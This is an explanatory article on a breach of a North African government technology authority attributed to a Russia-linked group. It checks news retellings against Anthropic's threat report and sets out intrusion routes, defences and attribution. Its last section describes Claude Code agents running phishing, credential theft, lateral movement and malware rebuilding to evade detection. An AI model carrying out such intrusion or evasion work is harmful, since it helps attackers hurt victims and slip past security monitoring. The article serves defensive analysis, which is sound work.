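# The AI-assisted breach of a North African government technology authority

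## What was reported and by whom

A hacking group broke into a government technology authority in North Africa and copied more than 300,000 national identity records, along with official registry data on more than half a million companies. This account comes from *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, a report published on 10 September 2026 by Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude. Anthropic links the group to Russian state espionage and says that it used AI at every point in its operations. The company does not name the country or the authority. In October the Institute for Security Studies (ISS), an African think tank in Pretoria, retold the case in an analysis of AI-driven threats to the continent, and a news headline then credited the finding to the institute.

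Claude is a family of large language models, programs that write text and computer code in response to instructions. Anthropic sells access to them, and its Threat Intelligence team investigates users who turn them to crime, spying or propaganda. Some of the team's findings go into threat reports, which are published accounts of malicious activity that a company has detected. Companies issue them partly to help other firms and governments recognise the same methods. Anthropic had published three in 2025, in March, August and November. The announcement of the August report (Anthropic, 2025) gave as examples a large extortion operation, a fraudulent employment scheme from North Korea and a criminal with only basic coding skills who sold AI-generated ransomware.

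The September 2026 report is 154 pages long, according to Al-Monitor's *Weapons, spyware and AI scams* (2026). It covers seven kinds of harm, including hacking, propaganda, surveillance, fraud and weapons development, and describes activity that Anthropic says it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The company chose the cases because they were notable or new, and warns that they aren't typical of misuse.

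Many of the hacking cases involve AI agents, which are language models that run in a loop with tools to carry out tasks over many steps. Someone gives the model a goal, and the model issues a command. Ordinary software runs the command and returns the result, which the model uses to choose its next command. A programmer can use an agent to find and fix a bug, and an intruder can use one to search somebody else's network. Claude is only the model inside the loop, and whoever runs the operation supplies the goal, the targets and often much of the surrounding software.

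### From the headline back to the source

On 15 October 2026, the news site iAfrica published Sean Whitehead's *ISS: AI Agents Used to Breach North African Government Database*. Anyone who read only the headline would think the ISS had discovered the breach.

The analysis behind the headline is the Institute for Security Studies' *Africa Must Prepare for AI-Powered Cyber Threats At Scale* (2026), by Karen Allen. The news service allAfrica dates its copy to 13 October. Allen begins with Anthropic's threat report, links to it, and introduces the North African case with the words "Anthropic's investigation found". Her two sentences on the case rely on Anthropic alone, and the institute did not investigate the breach itself.

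Her own reporting concerns the wider problem, and she uses this intrusion as one example in arguing that African governments need stronger defences. She interviewed Justin Hornsby, chief information officer of Alpha Group, who told her that "we are not seeing fully automated attacks quite yet" but that they could come. She also cites a warning from Interpol that 55% of reported cybercrimes across Africa were AI-enabled. Neither the interview nor the statistic adds information about this intrusion.

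Allen's account therefore rests on a single source, which had been public for about a month. The press had covered that source from the first day, but mostly for reasons other than the breach. Reuters' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) opened with a suspected Russia-linked espionage campaign and with Chinese AI firms that Anthropic accused of trying to copy Claude's abilities. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* began its summary with the same espionage campaign, which targeted more than 20 organisations. Also in September, the Senegalese site PressAfrik republished French broadcaster RFI's *L'IA d'Anthropic Claude a été utilisée pour des opérations d'influence*, which led with propaganda campaigns and mass-surveillance platforms in several African countries.

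The breach of the North African authority was part of an espionage campaign that Reuters and CyberScoop put near the top of their stories, but it was easy to miss in Anthropic's report, which covers it in four sentences. Everything published since about this victim is based on those sentences. Three of them, 63 words in all, appear between a paragraph on hijacked camera streams and another on email theft, in the section on GTG-20006, Anthropic's label for the group it holds responsible (GTG stands for Generative Threat Group, the company's term for groups it catches abusing AI). The fourth, in a list of targets, mentions the authority as an exception to the group's usual interest in Ukraine and military drones.

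### What changed in the retelling

According to Anthropic's brief account, the intruders stole credentials, which are the names, passwords, keys or tokens that prove a user's identity to a system. These credentials worked on a VPN appliance, a device at the edge of a network through which staff log in from outside. The intruders used them to take over the authority's central account server, which holds its user accounts and controls what each user can open. That allowed them, in Anthropic's words, to "exfiltrate its full credential database", meaning to copy it out of the authority's network.

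The same sentence lists the identity records and the company data after a colon, as if the credential database contained them. A credential database would not normally hold such records. Either the intruders took three separate things, or the authority kept records on citizens and companies in the same store as its logins. Anthropic does not say which.

Allen doesn't mention the credential database. She writes that the identity records and the company data "were exposed", which is weaker than Anthropic's account that the intruders copied the data. Security researchers often call data exposed when its owner has left a database open to the internet, even if nobody can show that an outsider took a copy. The ISS wording may also overstate what happened afterwards, because "exposed" can suggest that the records are now public, and Anthropic reports no leak or sale.

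Allen also leaves out the group. She names Russia as a key player in influence campaigns in Africa but names no culprit for the breach, so a reader could easily assume that ordinary criminals stole the records to sell them. Anthropic describes the intrusion as part of a state-linked espionage campaign. Whether or not the evidence supports this, espionage is a different kind of event from criminal theft for the government concerned.

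Allen also leaves out the method of entry, so AI is the only means of attack in the story. The attackers used stolen logins for a remote-access device, which is among the oldest ways into an organisation. Anthropic says that none of the operations in its report depended on an entirely novel technique.

Allen writes that Anthropic found "its AI agents" had gathered information and helped to hack into the authority, and Whitehead mentioned the agents in his headline. Anthropic's three sentences on the intrusion don't mention AI. They say that "the actor", meaning the group, stole the credentials, took over the server and removed the data. Anthropic says later that the actor "used AI at every point in their operations", and the list that follows, from reconnaissance to the sorting of stolen files, describes the campaign as a whole.

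It is reasonable to infer that AI agents had some part in the North African intrusion too, since "every point" is a sweeping phrase and Anthropic presents the case as an example of AI misuse. But nobody has published which steps against this victim an agent carried out, or how much a person did by hand. The phrase "its AI agents" is also a little misleading, because GTG-20006 built and directed the automated workflows, and Anthropic supplied the model and the coding tool, Claude Code, that they ran on.

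Allen describes the company data slightly differently from Anthropic. Allen refers to data "from" more than 500,000 companies, which might suggest that each one was breached, while Anthropic refers to "commercial registry data". A commercial registry is the state's official record of the companies in a country, so the intruders could have taken all of this data from the government without breaching any company. Allen's figures match Anthropic's. Both count identity records, which may not equal the number of people affected.

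Allen also puts two phrases about the breach in quotation marks, "reconnaissance missions" and "build the infrastructure". Neither appears in the text of the report on Anthropic's website. The closest passages are an entry headed "Reconnaissance", which describes how the group used AI to examine email and remote-access systems and build lists of targets, and a remark that it used AI to "set up the phishing infrastructure" (phishing is the use of deceptive messages to trick people into giving up access). Both describe the whole campaign. Allen's words would be acceptable as paraphrase, but the quotation marks give the impression that Anthropic wrote them about this authority.

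Allen's other quotations also appear in Anthropic's report, but she puts one under the wrong country. Two phrases about fake grassroots posts and a divided opposition in Kenya are accurate and correctly placed. A third, about using Claude to "humanize and refine batches of 50 pre-drafted topics and tweets", is also from the Kenyan case, but Allen includes it in her paragraph on the Democratic Republic of the Congo. She also describes "a web of fake radio stations" in the Central African Republic, while Anthropic describes one station, Radio Lengo Songo, which broadcasts on a real frequency. These look like mistakes made in condensing a very long document. They are a good reason to follow Anthropic's wording where the two accounts differ, but they don't cast doubt on the breach.

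### What is public and what is not

Anthropic's own report leaves some gaps. The company is the only source for the case, it made the tool that the intruders used, and it chose what to leave out. It does not name the authority, and the report's hacking section also leaves an airline, an energy company and a Southeast Asian government agency unnamed. Anthropic does name suspected perpetrators and, in the section on surveillance, the Malian intelligence service for which a consultant built a surveillance system.

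Anthropic also does not give the date of the intrusion or say how long the intruders stayed inside the network. It says that its hacking cases span December 2025 to August 2026, which gives only a rough window for the intrusion.

It is unclear whether the authority knows what happened to it, which is perhaps the most important gap for the people in the records. Anthropic says that in each hacking case it shared intelligence with authorities and industry partners "where appropriate", which may or may not include the government in question. Anthropic also says it engaged with victims of another set of intrusions in the same report, by suspected affiliates of the criminal collective ShinyHunters, but it makes no such statement about GTG-20006.

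Anthropic also says it disrupted the activity in every case. For an AI company, this mainly means banning accounts and making similar misuse easier to catch. These measures can stop a group from using Claude, but they can't retrieve files the group has already copied. Anthropic does not say where the North African records are now or who has seen them.

| Point | What is public |
|---|---|
| Type of victim | A government technology authority in North Africa |
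| Data taken | A full credential database, more than 300,000 national identity records, and commercial registry data on more than 500,000 companies |
| Route | Stolen credentials for a VPN appliance, then control of the central account server |
| Group | GTG-20006, which Anthropic links to Russian state espionage |
| Country | Not public |
| Name of the agency | Not public |
| Date of the intrusion | Not public; Anthropic's hacking cases span December 2025 to August 2026 |
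| Whether anyone told the victim | Not public |
| Whether the data has surfaced | Not public; Anthropic reports no leak or sale |

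## How the intruders got in and took the data

The intruders went from a VPN appliance to the central account server, and from there to the data. Anthropic names no products and gives no other technical detail. Government security agencies have often described the same route, and their guidance explains how it usually works, though it can't show exactly what happened at this authority.

### The login at the edge

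When someone logs in from home or a branch office, the VPN appliance checks who they are and then opens an encrypted tunnel between their computer and the internal network. Through the tunnel, the computer can reach much of what it could reach from a desk in the building, even if the person who logged in is an intruder using a stolen password.

The appliance must be reachable from the internet for staff to use it, so strangers can try to log in too. According to *Mitigation strategies for edge devices*, a guide from the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence and cyber security agency, such devices are appealing targets because they are typically hard to monitor and can reach other machines on the network. Over two months, the agency counted 212,000 edge devices in Australia that were visible from the public internet.

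Anthropic says that the group "stole credentials to a VPN appliance", which could mean an employee's VPN login or an administrator's login to the appliance itself. An employee's login would have let the intruders in as that employee. An administrator's login would have been worse, because the appliance's settings can include other users' passwords and a map of the network behind it.

Anthropic does not explain the theft either. Intruders often guess passwords, try ones leaked from other sites, or infect an employee's computer with software that collects saved logins. GTG-20006 had a tool for collecting passwords from web browsers, but Anthropic does not say that the group used it here. The group may instead have exploited a software flaw in the appliance. In the Cutting Edge campaign, which ran from December 2023 to February 2024, intruders exploited previously unknown flaws in Ivanti VPN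 appliances, then altered the login page to record what staff typed.

The defence that would have worked depends on how the theft happened. Patching, which means installing a manufacturer's fixes, closes software flaws. The Australian Signals Directorate (2025) tells organisations to patch internet-facing devices within 48 hours if the flaw is critical or a working attack exists. But a patch doesn't stop an intruder who already has a password, or remove one who got in earlier.

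Some devices can no longer be patched because the manufacturer has stopped issuing fixes. *Reducing the Attack Surface for End-of-Support Edge Devices* (2026), a fact sheet from the US cyber security agency CISA, the FBI and their British counterpart, warns that state-backed hackers use such devices as entry points. CISA has also ordered US civilian agencies to list theirs within three months and replace those already out of support within a year, according to Help Net Security's *CISA orders US federal agencies to replace unsupported edge devices*. Nobody has said that the North African appliance was old or unpatched.

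If the intruders had only a password, a phishing-resistant login would probably have stopped them. A security key or passkey relies on a secret that never leaves the user's device. The device uses it to answer a new challenge from the genuine site at each login, so a fake login page collects nothing an intruder can use later. The Australian agency recommends phishing-resistant logins for all remote access. They are not a complete defence. In 2023, attackers used a flaw called Citrix Bleed to hijack sessions and bypass multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password.

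A VPN login normally leaves a record of the account, the time and the internet address. When an intruder uses a valid password, the record looks much like any other, so defenders have to notice something unusual, such as a connection from an unexpected country or a second session while the real employee is logged in.

### From one login to every account

The central account server is much more useful to an intruder than the VPN, because the systems that hold mailboxes and shared folders rely on it to confirm who an employee is and what that person may open. Microsoft's Active Directory is the most widely used product of this kind, but Anthropic does not say whether the authority used it.

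With central accounts, staff need only one login and an administrator can cut off a departing employee in one place. But whoever controls the server can give themselves access to almost anything. Agencies from five countries warn in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Detecting and mitigating Active Directory compromises* that an intruder who controls Active Directory has privileged access to every system and user it manages, including email, file servers and important business applications.

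Anthropic says the group used the VPN credentials to take over the account server, but it doesn't explain how, and an ordinary VPN login doesn't give anyone that power. One possibility is that an employee's VPN password also opened other systems, since many VPN appliances check passwords against the central account server. Another is that the group used an account the appliance itself had for looking up users. In a directive quoted by the security training institute SANS, CISA gives "integrations with identity management systems" as one reason attackers like edge devices.

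An administrator may also have used the same password for both machines, in which case that password would have been enough. Otherwise the intruders had to gain higher privileges. Any ordinary Active Directory user can see enough of the system to search it for weaknesses, and forgotten permissions sometimes let an intruder move through several accounts to one with full control.

That climb is harder when administrators use their most powerful accounts only on the most sensitive machines, and do their email and everyday work under separate, ordinary accounts. An intruder who captures a laptop or a VPN appliance then won't find a password there that works on the account server. Network segmentation, which divides a network into parts with controlled connections between them, adds another barrier. The Australian Signals Directorate advises organisations to put account servers in their own segment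 and block every connection that isn't essential. For example, it says an edge device should never start a remote desktop session on an account server.

The agency also advises keeping edge-device logins separate from the main account system, though it concedes that central accounts make it easier to trace who did what and to revoke access quickly.

A takeover can leave clear traces. For instance, account servers routinely copy their contents to one another, and an intruder with enough rights can request the same copy, including passwords. Such a request from a machine that isn't an account server deserves immediate attention. Many other attacks on Active Directory produce the same log entries as ordinary work, so defenders can easily miss them.

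The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say that skilled intruders can stay inside Active Directory for months or even years, and that removing them may require anything from resetting every password to rebuilding the whole system. Anthropic cut off the group's access to Claude, but this did not remove any access it still had to the authority's network. Whether the intruders still had access at that point is not public.

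### Copying the records out

The intruders had to move the data from the authority's systems to a machine they controlled. Organisations can make this difficult by blocking outgoing connections to destinations they have not approved. They can also set alerts for unusual transfers. The Australian Signals Directorate lists large, unexpected transfers from an edge device to the internet among the events that staff should investigate as soon as possible.

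The volume of data leaving the network may not have helped defenders detect the theft. If each identity record was a kilobyte of plain text, 300,000 of them would total about 300 megabytes, which could go unnoticed in a normal day's traffic. With a 100-kilobyte photograph attached to each, the total would be about 30 gigabytes and much easier to spot. Anthropic does not say what the records contained. An alert on the number of records an account opens would be more reliable than one on traffic volume, since few employees have any reason to read hundreds of thousands of identity records in one go.

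In October 2025, two months before the period that Anthropic's report covers, the Australian Signals Directorate published a fictional scenario to show managers how a poorly defended company loses its data. Intruders use one compromised account to log in to an old VPN that doesn't require a second proof of identity. They move freely because the network has no internal barriers, find customers' identity records and spend weeks copying them out unnoticed. The agency evidently thought this was a typical failure, but the scenario doesn't show which of those weaknesses, if any, the North African authority had.

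### What the "credential database" might be

According to Anthropic's wording, the identity records and company data were in the authority's "full credential database". Such a database normally holds usernames, scrambled passwords and what each user is allowed to access. The authority's own staff would account for a few thousand entries at most, so staff accounts alone would not explain the number of records.

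One possibility is a shared login system for the public. Many governments let people and businesses use a single account for taxes, permits and other online services, and a technology authority would be a natural choice to run such a system. The account database could include a national identity number for each person and a registration number for each firm, which would make Anthropic's sentence almost literally correct. The figure of 300,000 fits a service that only some people have joined, since every country in North Africa has millions of inhabitants. A service used mainly by businesses might also explain why companies outnumber people, which is otherwise a little strange.

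The intruders may instead have taken the credential database and then used their control of the account server to open other databases, including an identity register and the commercial registry. Such intrusions usually happen this way. If so, Anthropic described several thefts in one sentence, and the colon in it is misleading. The identity records would have to be an extract or a partial register, given the size of any North African population. CyberScoop's summary of the theft listed the identity records and the registry data but left out the credential database, so it doesn't show whether this reading is correct.

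"Credential" probably means a login here, because Anthropic uses "credentials" that way in the sentence just before and is unlikely to have changed the meaning in the next. It could also mean an identity document, as it sometimes does among people who build identity systems. In that case the database would hold official identities, and the intruders might have taken no passwords at all.

The authority's response depends on what the intruders accessed. If they copied a public login system, citizens and firms may need new passwords. If they went on to other databases, investigators have more systems to check, and barriers between those systems might have protected some of the data. Access to further databases seems more likely, but Anthropic's report does not confirm it.

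### The same route through FortiGate devices

AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) documents the same route in far more detail. Amazon's threat intelligence team tracked a Russian-speaking intruder, probably one criminal or a small group, who got into more than 600 FortiGate devices in over 55 countries between 11 January and 18 February 2026. FortiGate devices are firewalls that often also serve as VPN appliances. The team could follow the operation closely because the intruder had left attack plans, victims' settings and source code on a server that anyone could open.

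The intruder searched the internet for FortiGate devices with a publicly reachable management page and tried common passwords on them. The devices required only a password to log in, and some passwords were weak. Amazon saw no use of flaws in the FortiGate software. Once inside, the intruder copied each device's settings, which contained recoverable VPN passwords and the layout of the network behind it. The intruder used these to connect through the VPN as a normal user would, then ran a tool to look for account servers.

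At several organisations the intruder took over Active Directory and extracted what Amazon calls "complete credential databases". Amazon uses the term for scrambled passwords from account servers, which suggests that Anthropic's similar phrase would not by itself cover identity or company records. In at least one case the most powerful administrator's password was available in plain text, possibly because somebody had also used it on the firewall.

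The figure of 600 is a count of devices, and some organisations had more than one. AWS does not say how many account servers were taken over, so there is no way to calculate how often a captured VPN device led to control of the network.

The intruder used several commercial AI services to plan attacks and write tools, but mostly failed at anything beyond the simplest methods because victims had patched the software or closed the necessary connections. In notes on one victim, the intruder described the main targets as "well-protected" and recorded no usable way in. When faced with such defences, the intruder moved on to easier victims.

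That is good evidence for basic precautions against criminals who will take any victim, but weaker evidence that they work against GTG-20006, whose human operators chose their targets individually. A spy who wants a particular government's files has more reason to keep trying than a thief who can get money from another organisation.

### Familiar methods at a faster pace

Anthropic says that no operation in its report depended on an entirely novel technique. The same report describes a hacktivist who used a previously undocumented flaw in the website software WordPress, and a Chinese-speaking group that searched for unknown flaws in security products, so the claim must be about kinds of attack rather than individual flaws. It fits the North African intrusion. In an earlier warning about VPNs, reported in ITPro's *NSA and CISA offer new security guidance for VPNs*, US agencies said that such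 break-ins could lead to "large-scale compromise of the corporate network or identity infrastructure".

The defences against this kind of attack were well known before AI agents existed, but many organisations still hadn't adopted them. Some of those organisations may have escaped because breaking in would have taken more work than the data was worth. Anthropic argues that AI reduces the labour needed for each attack, which makes marginal targets worthwhile. That might help explain why a group interested mainly in Ukraine and drones broke into a North African technology authority, though it might equally have had a specific reason to want the records.

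Anthropic does not say how long the North African breach took. It reports that other breaches were completed in two to three hours. In one, suspected ShinyHunters affiliates went from a single stolen developer token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours.

For comparison, the Australian Signals Directorate praises how a disability support provider responded to an intrusion through Citrix Bleed in November 2023. The provider's IT team spotted a session from a foreign address and within 75 minutes had blocked certain overseas connections. Within three hours of the unauthorised activity, it had shut off all access to the system from outside Australia. The intrusion affected only two users. A response that quick would have had a fair chance against a three-hour attack, but this team was well prepared and noticed the login promptly. An organisation that doesn't check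 its alerts over the weekend would have no chance of stopping such an attack on a Saturday night.

The provider also benefited from a setting that an administrator had changed earlier, which allowed each user only one session at a time and limited what the intruder could do. This setting works during an attack without anyone having to respond, as do phishing-resistant logins, network segmentation and separate administrator accounts. An alert helps only if somebody acts on it.

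In June CISA (2026) warned that AI may reduce the time between a patch's release and an attack on unpatched systems. Its new directive cut the shortest patching deadline for US civilian agencies to three days, as HSToday's *CISA Issues New Directive* reported, and in some cases they must also check whether an intruder got in before the patch. The Five Eyes cyber security agencies, from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US, now advise leaders to assume that breaches will happen, prepare to contain them quickly and use AI to watch for unusual behaviour.

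A system could also contain a breach automatically, for example by disconnecting a VPN user who suddenly requests a copy of every password. A false alarm would lock out real staff, and at an authority that runs public services, it might interrupt those services. That risk is probably worth taking for such an unusual request. It is harder to justify for a login from an unfamiliar country, which could easily be an official on a business trip.

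Criminals who plan to demand a ransom benefit from finishing before anyone notices, but an espionage group may prefer to stay hidden and keep collecting data. The North African authority could have had three hours or several months to catch the intruders.

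## Who carried out the intrusion

Anthropic discusses GTG-20006 under the heading "Russian espionage". It describes only one member of the group, a Russian speaker who uses the handle "JackPoterz". Anthropic calls this person "one of the operators", so there were at least two, but it does not say how many people took part, where they were or who paid them.

The group targeted more than 20 organisations, including government ministries, intelligence bodies, embassies, think tanks and arms companies. Most were in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, with some in the Middle East and Asia. The count includes organisations that appeared only in the group's plans or early scans, so the group may not have broken into all of them. The count also seems low, because the group scanned email and remote-access systems at more than two dozen Ukrainian government organisations alone.

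The group's other main interest was military drones. It copied mailboxes in bulk from at least two makers of drone components and stole the software development kit for a drone's vision system. It then spent several days working out the system's design, its suppliers and the company's planned releases. Russia has an obvious reason to want this information during its war with Ukraine. The North African authority has no such obvious connection to the war, and neither does the other exception Anthropic names, a Southeast Asian government body concerned with shipping.

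### How the group usually worked

The group mainly got in through device code phishing, which abuses a sign-in method meant for televisions and other devices that can't show a normal login page. Normally, the device displays a short code, and its owner enters the code on a web page on a phone or computer to sign the device in. In the attack, the attacker starts this process on their own machine and sends the code to the victim with a plausible reason to enter it. The victim enters it on Microsoft's genuine page, so there is no fake login page to notice. Once the victim completes any security checks there, Microsoft signs the attacker in.

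Anthropic says the group built an email espionage platform partly around this trick and used it to take mail from at least eight organisations, including a national prosecutor's office, a military education institute and a regional intergovernmental organisation.

The group also reached people through hotel Wi-Fi. It compromised at least three companies that run guest networks for hotels, then used administrators' logins to change the companies' DNS records, which match website names to the numerical addresses of servers. Guests' devices then connected to the group's servers, which displayed fake prompts meant to get guests to install malware. The group combined guest details from hotel management systems with data from the guests' devices to decide whom to pursue further. It was particularly interested in people connected with Ukraine, including officials and drone makers.

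The group also took over WhatsApp accounts by linking its own devices to them through the feature that lets people read their messages on a laptop as well as a phone. The news site CyberInsider describes attackers, probably the same group, doing this in May and June 2026. A fake page invited the victim to a secure call and asked for a phone number. The attackers used the number to start a real linking request, then showed the victim the code that WhatsApp generated. Anyone who followed the instructions gave the attackers access to the account. According to Anthropic, GTG-20006 suppressed read receipts so that victims wouldn't notice, and exported conversations in Russian and Ukrainian. Its targets included at least two former senior Ukrainian officials.

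These methods mostly capture one person's account at a time, whereas the North African takeover gave the group control of everyone's accounts. The group also scanned remote-access systems in Ukraine, so the takeover was not entirely unusual for it, but it is the only one of its kind that Anthropic describes in the campaign.

### What Anthropic says about Midnight Blizzard

Midnight Blizzard is Microsoft's name for a hacking group that other companies call APT29, Cozy Bear or BlueBravo. The US and British governments attribute it to the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service. Microsoft (2026) says the group mainly targets governments, diplomats, NGOs and IT service providers, mostly in the US and Europe, and that its objectives rarely change.

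Anthropic connects GTG-20006 to this group in a single sentence: "Our attribution is consistent with public reporting linking the actor to Midnight Blizzard." This means only that other organisations have made the link and that Anthropic's own findings fit it. Anthropic does not say that it reached the same conclusion independently, and it gives no level of confidence. Its account of the group doesn't mention the SVR. News coverage, such as Reuters' story and The Insider's *Russia-linked hackers used Claude agents to target Ukraine* (2026), added the SVR attribution that Western governments had already made.

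Anthropic's own evidence is that one operator speaks Russian and that this person's methods and targets are "consistent with Russian state-nexus espionage". The language proves little, because two other Russian-speaking groups in the same report are after money. Technical skill no longer helps much either, because Anthropic says AI has made sophistication an unreliable sign of who is behind an operation. The remaining evidence is the choice of targets, which points strongly towards Moscow, and the work of other companies.

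### What Microsoft and Google add

On 31 July 2026, six weeks before Anthropic's report, Microsoft described the hotel attacks, which it called CaptiveCrunch. It attributed them to Storm-2945, which it considers a sub-group of Midnight Blizzard. Storm-2945's device code phishing resembled that of another Midnight Blizzard sub-group in 2025. Storm-2945 also extracted email through Microsoft Graph, an interface to Microsoft's cloud services, approached people through messaging apps and chose similar victims. Another group could imitate any of these habits, but imitating all of them would take some effort.

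Anthropic says CaptiveCrunch is the method GTG-20006 used against hotel guests, but it never says outright that GTG-20006 and Storm-2945 are the same group. The two are almost certainly the same, or at least share tools. Anthropic's list of GTG-20006's malware includes CloudSyncSvc, and Microsoft found malware that posed as a "Cloud Sync Service" and was controlled from a panel branded "CloudSync Console". Both companies also describe a password stealer that blocks security updates on the victim's computer, and attackers who register their own devices with a victim's organisation to keep their access.

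Google's Threat Intelligence Group followed on 20 August with *Distinct Clusters Target Individuals of Interest to Russia* (2026), which tracks Storm-2945 as UNC7005. CyberInsider reports that Google has high confidence in a Russian nexus but only moderate confidence that UNC7005 is associated with APT29. Google's assessment is probably the best public guide to how certain the attribution is, and it gives more support for a connection to Russia than for the claim that the hackers work for the SVR.

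*Fake Conferences, OAuth and WhatsApp* (Paganini, 2026) contains some of the evidence for that judgement. UNC7005 used an email address nearly identical to one used a year earlier by UNC6293, another group Google associates with APT29. But UNC7005 was less skilled and more careless than UNC6293. In May it sent fake invitations to GLOBSEC, an international forum, with a registration form that still referred to an "Embassy security policy", apparently because someone had reused an old template without checking it. The group also infected victims with password stealers sold to criminals as a service.

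This carelessness could mean that UNC7005 is a junior team within the SVR, a contractor, or outsiders who have borrowed some of APT29's methods. The comparison with UNC6293 is somewhat shaky, because the link between UNC6293 and APT29 is also uncertain. Roncone and Shields (2025), writing for Google, made that link with low confidence, and Google has since raised its confidence to moderate.

ReliaQuest, the security firm that first described the hotel attacks, noticed similarities to an operation by APT28 but made no clear attribution, according to SecurityWeek. APT28, also known as Forest Blizzard, is a different group from Midnight Blizzard and belongs to Russian military intelligence. Microsoft's *SOHO router compromise leads to DNS hijacking and adversary-in-the-middle attacks* (2026) had already shown that Forest Blizzard was hijacking DNS through home and small-office routers. Microsoft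 acknowledged the resemblance when it attributed CaptiveCrunch to Midnight Blizzard. Investigators therefore can't use DNS hijacking to tell the two Russian services apart. If Microsoft is wrong, it may well be wrong only about which agency was responsible, which would make little practical difference to the North African government.

Microsoft, Google and Anthropic should not be counted as three independent sources. Microsoft thanked Anthropic and OpenAI for helping with its investigation, and Anthropic then cited public reporting in support of its own attribution, so both accounts may rest on some of the same evidence. Google had at least some evidence of its own, since it had been adding the group's fake Microsoft domains to its blocklists before Microsoft published.

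### Whether the attribution covers this breach

Microsoft does not mention the North African authority in its report, and neither do Paganini or CyberInsider in their accounts of Google's research. Only Anthropic says that "the same actor" was responsible. It cites the operator's methods and targets as grounds for suspecting the Russian state, but this breach is unusual in both.

Anthropic presumably had some other reason to connect the breach to the group. Most likely the same Claude accounts were involved, which Anthropic could have seen directly. That would be good evidence that the same people carried out the breach, but weaker evidence that they did it for the Russian state, because a contractor may have several clients and a government hacker may do private work. Nobody has published evidence of either here, but a reader could accept the whole case against Midnight Blizzard and reasonably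 be less certain about the North African breach.

The link to Storm-2945 may also help date the breach. Microsoft and Google both trace the group's activity to February 2026. If GTG-20006 is the same group and began work around then, the breach probably happened between February and August, a slightly narrower window than the one Anthropic gives for all its hacking cases. The group could have been active earlier without either company noticing.

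### Russia's response

The Russian embassy in Washington did not immediately respond when Reuters asked for comment on 10 September, and Russia does not seem to have replied publicly to Anthropic's report since.

On 14 July, Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov rejected British and EU accusations of Russian cyberattacks. Mironov (2026), in *В Кремле отреагировали на обвинения Европы о якобы причастности РФ к кибератакам*, quotes him as saying that Russia had for many years been accused of things it had no part in. Vladimir Putin had complained in June that European governments made such claims on the basis of "highly likely", according to Rossiyskaya Gazeta's *Песков* (2026). Both men spoke before Microsoft or Anthropic published, so neither was responding to the allegations about this campaign.

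Their complaint about missing proof is partly justified here. Anthropic published indicators of compromise, which are traces such as internet addresses that help defenders recognise an intruder. Martin (2026), in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*, compares this favourably with similar reports from OpenAI. But an internet address can't show who employs JackPoterz, and no company has published evidence that does. Governments may have such evidence from their own spying, but would have good reason to keep it secret.

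### Why the group might have wanted the data

Anthropic gives no motive for the breach, and no named analyst seems to have proposed one. Any explanation is therefore an inference from the group's other activities and from what it took.

Most plausibly, the group wanted a way into the rest of the government. A technology authority often runs systems for other ministries, much as an IT service provider does for its clients, and Microsoft lists such providers among Midnight Blizzard's main targets. Microsoft also says that the group often works through valid accounts and sometimes attacks the systems that verify logins. The North African breach would fit this pattern well. Real government email accounts would also be useful for phishing diplomats, who have learned to distrust invitations from strangers. If so, the identity and company records may have been secondary.

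The identity records could have been valuable in their own right, though. An intelligence service can use them to check who somebody is, or to learn more about an official it is already interested in. GTG-20006 clearly saw value in combining datasets, since it did so with hotel guests. But the records cover far less than the full population, so they would be of limited use for looking up a particular person unless they happened to include the right people, such as civil servants.

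The group may have wanted the company data for reasons related to trade. It studied the suppliers behind a Ukrainian-linked industry, and a commercial registry could help it identify the firms and people selling components. The registry could also help Russia find trading partners that might get around sanctions. Peskov said in July that Russia had learned to bypass restrictions and would continue to do so, Rossiyskaya Gazeta reported. But this explanation is speculative, and one weakness is that many countries let anyone look up a company free or for a small fee. A thief would mainly gain the whole registry at once, any details missing from the public version, and the ability to search for particular firms without revealing an interest in them.

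Russia also has political interests in Africa. Euronews' *Russia used Claude AI for espionage, disinformation and drone swarms* (2026) mentions pro-Kremlin disinformation there but attributes it to separate operators, whom nobody has connected to this breach.

The group may also have had no particular reason to choose this authority and simply found a working VPN login during its scans. Copying everything would then have taken little effort, and the group could decide later whether any of it was useful. However, Anthropic names only two exceptions to the group's usual interests. If the group broke into whatever it could, the list of victims would probably look more random, though Anthropic may have left out the less interesting ones.

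Finally, someone in the group may have wanted to sell the data for personal profit. This is probably the least likely explanation, because the rest of the campaign looks like espionage, but it would become much more plausible if the records turned up on a criminal market. If somebody uses the stolen logins to enter other ministries, the group probably breached the authority to gain that access.

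## What the AI agents did and what people did

People in GTG-20006 chose the targets, and AI agents did much of the work that followed. Anthropic describes this division of work only for the campaign as a whole, so any account of what the agents did in the North African breach is an inference.

### How the group organised the work

A person starts an agent-run operation by picking an organisation and giving the agent a goal, such as finding the organisation's internet-connected systems. The agent then follows written procedures, known in Claude Code as skills, which the model loads when a job requires them. A skill might list which tools to run, in what order, and how to save the results, and sometimes has small programs attached. The agent leaves its findings for a person to review.

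According to Anthropic, people stepped into GTG-20006's phishing operations mainly to modify skills when a workflow needed refining. Because a skill stores the procedure, nobody has to explain the job again for every new target, and a person can fix a mistake once for later runs.

Agents handled the rest of the phishing. They researched and registered domain names, set up email servers, sent the emails, and watched for victims who had fallen for them. This work is tedious but not especially difficult, and a group that does it by hand needs staff.

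### What the group used AI for

Before an attack, the group used AI to identify the email and remote-access systems organisations were running. It also had AI collect public information about possible victims and turn it into target lists for phishing.

AI then took part in the break-ins. Under the group's direction, Claude ran commands on victims' systems, harvested credentials and moved from one machine to another inside networks. The agent did the steps that someone using a chatbot would have to do themselves, including running each command, making sense of the result and asking for the next one.

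Once inside, the group used AI to extract and organise hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. Spies who copy whole mailboxes have to sort them because most of the messages have no intelligence value. To keep its access, the group also automated the registration of its own devices with victims' cloud services, so that the victims' systems would treat those devices as legitimate.

The most automated work was the upkeep of the group's malware. Agents checked whether security products had begun to detect it. If so, they altered and rebuilt it until the products no longer detected it. The new version then went to the servers that delivered malware to victims.

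When security companies learn to recognise attackers' tools, the attackers normally have to spend time making new ones. If agents make the replacements, the attackers save much of that time. Anthropic says that capable attackers can now outpace new detections "at least in theory". That qualification is sensible because a rebuilt password stealer may look new but still has to read the saved passwords, and security software can watch for that behaviour as well as for familiar files.

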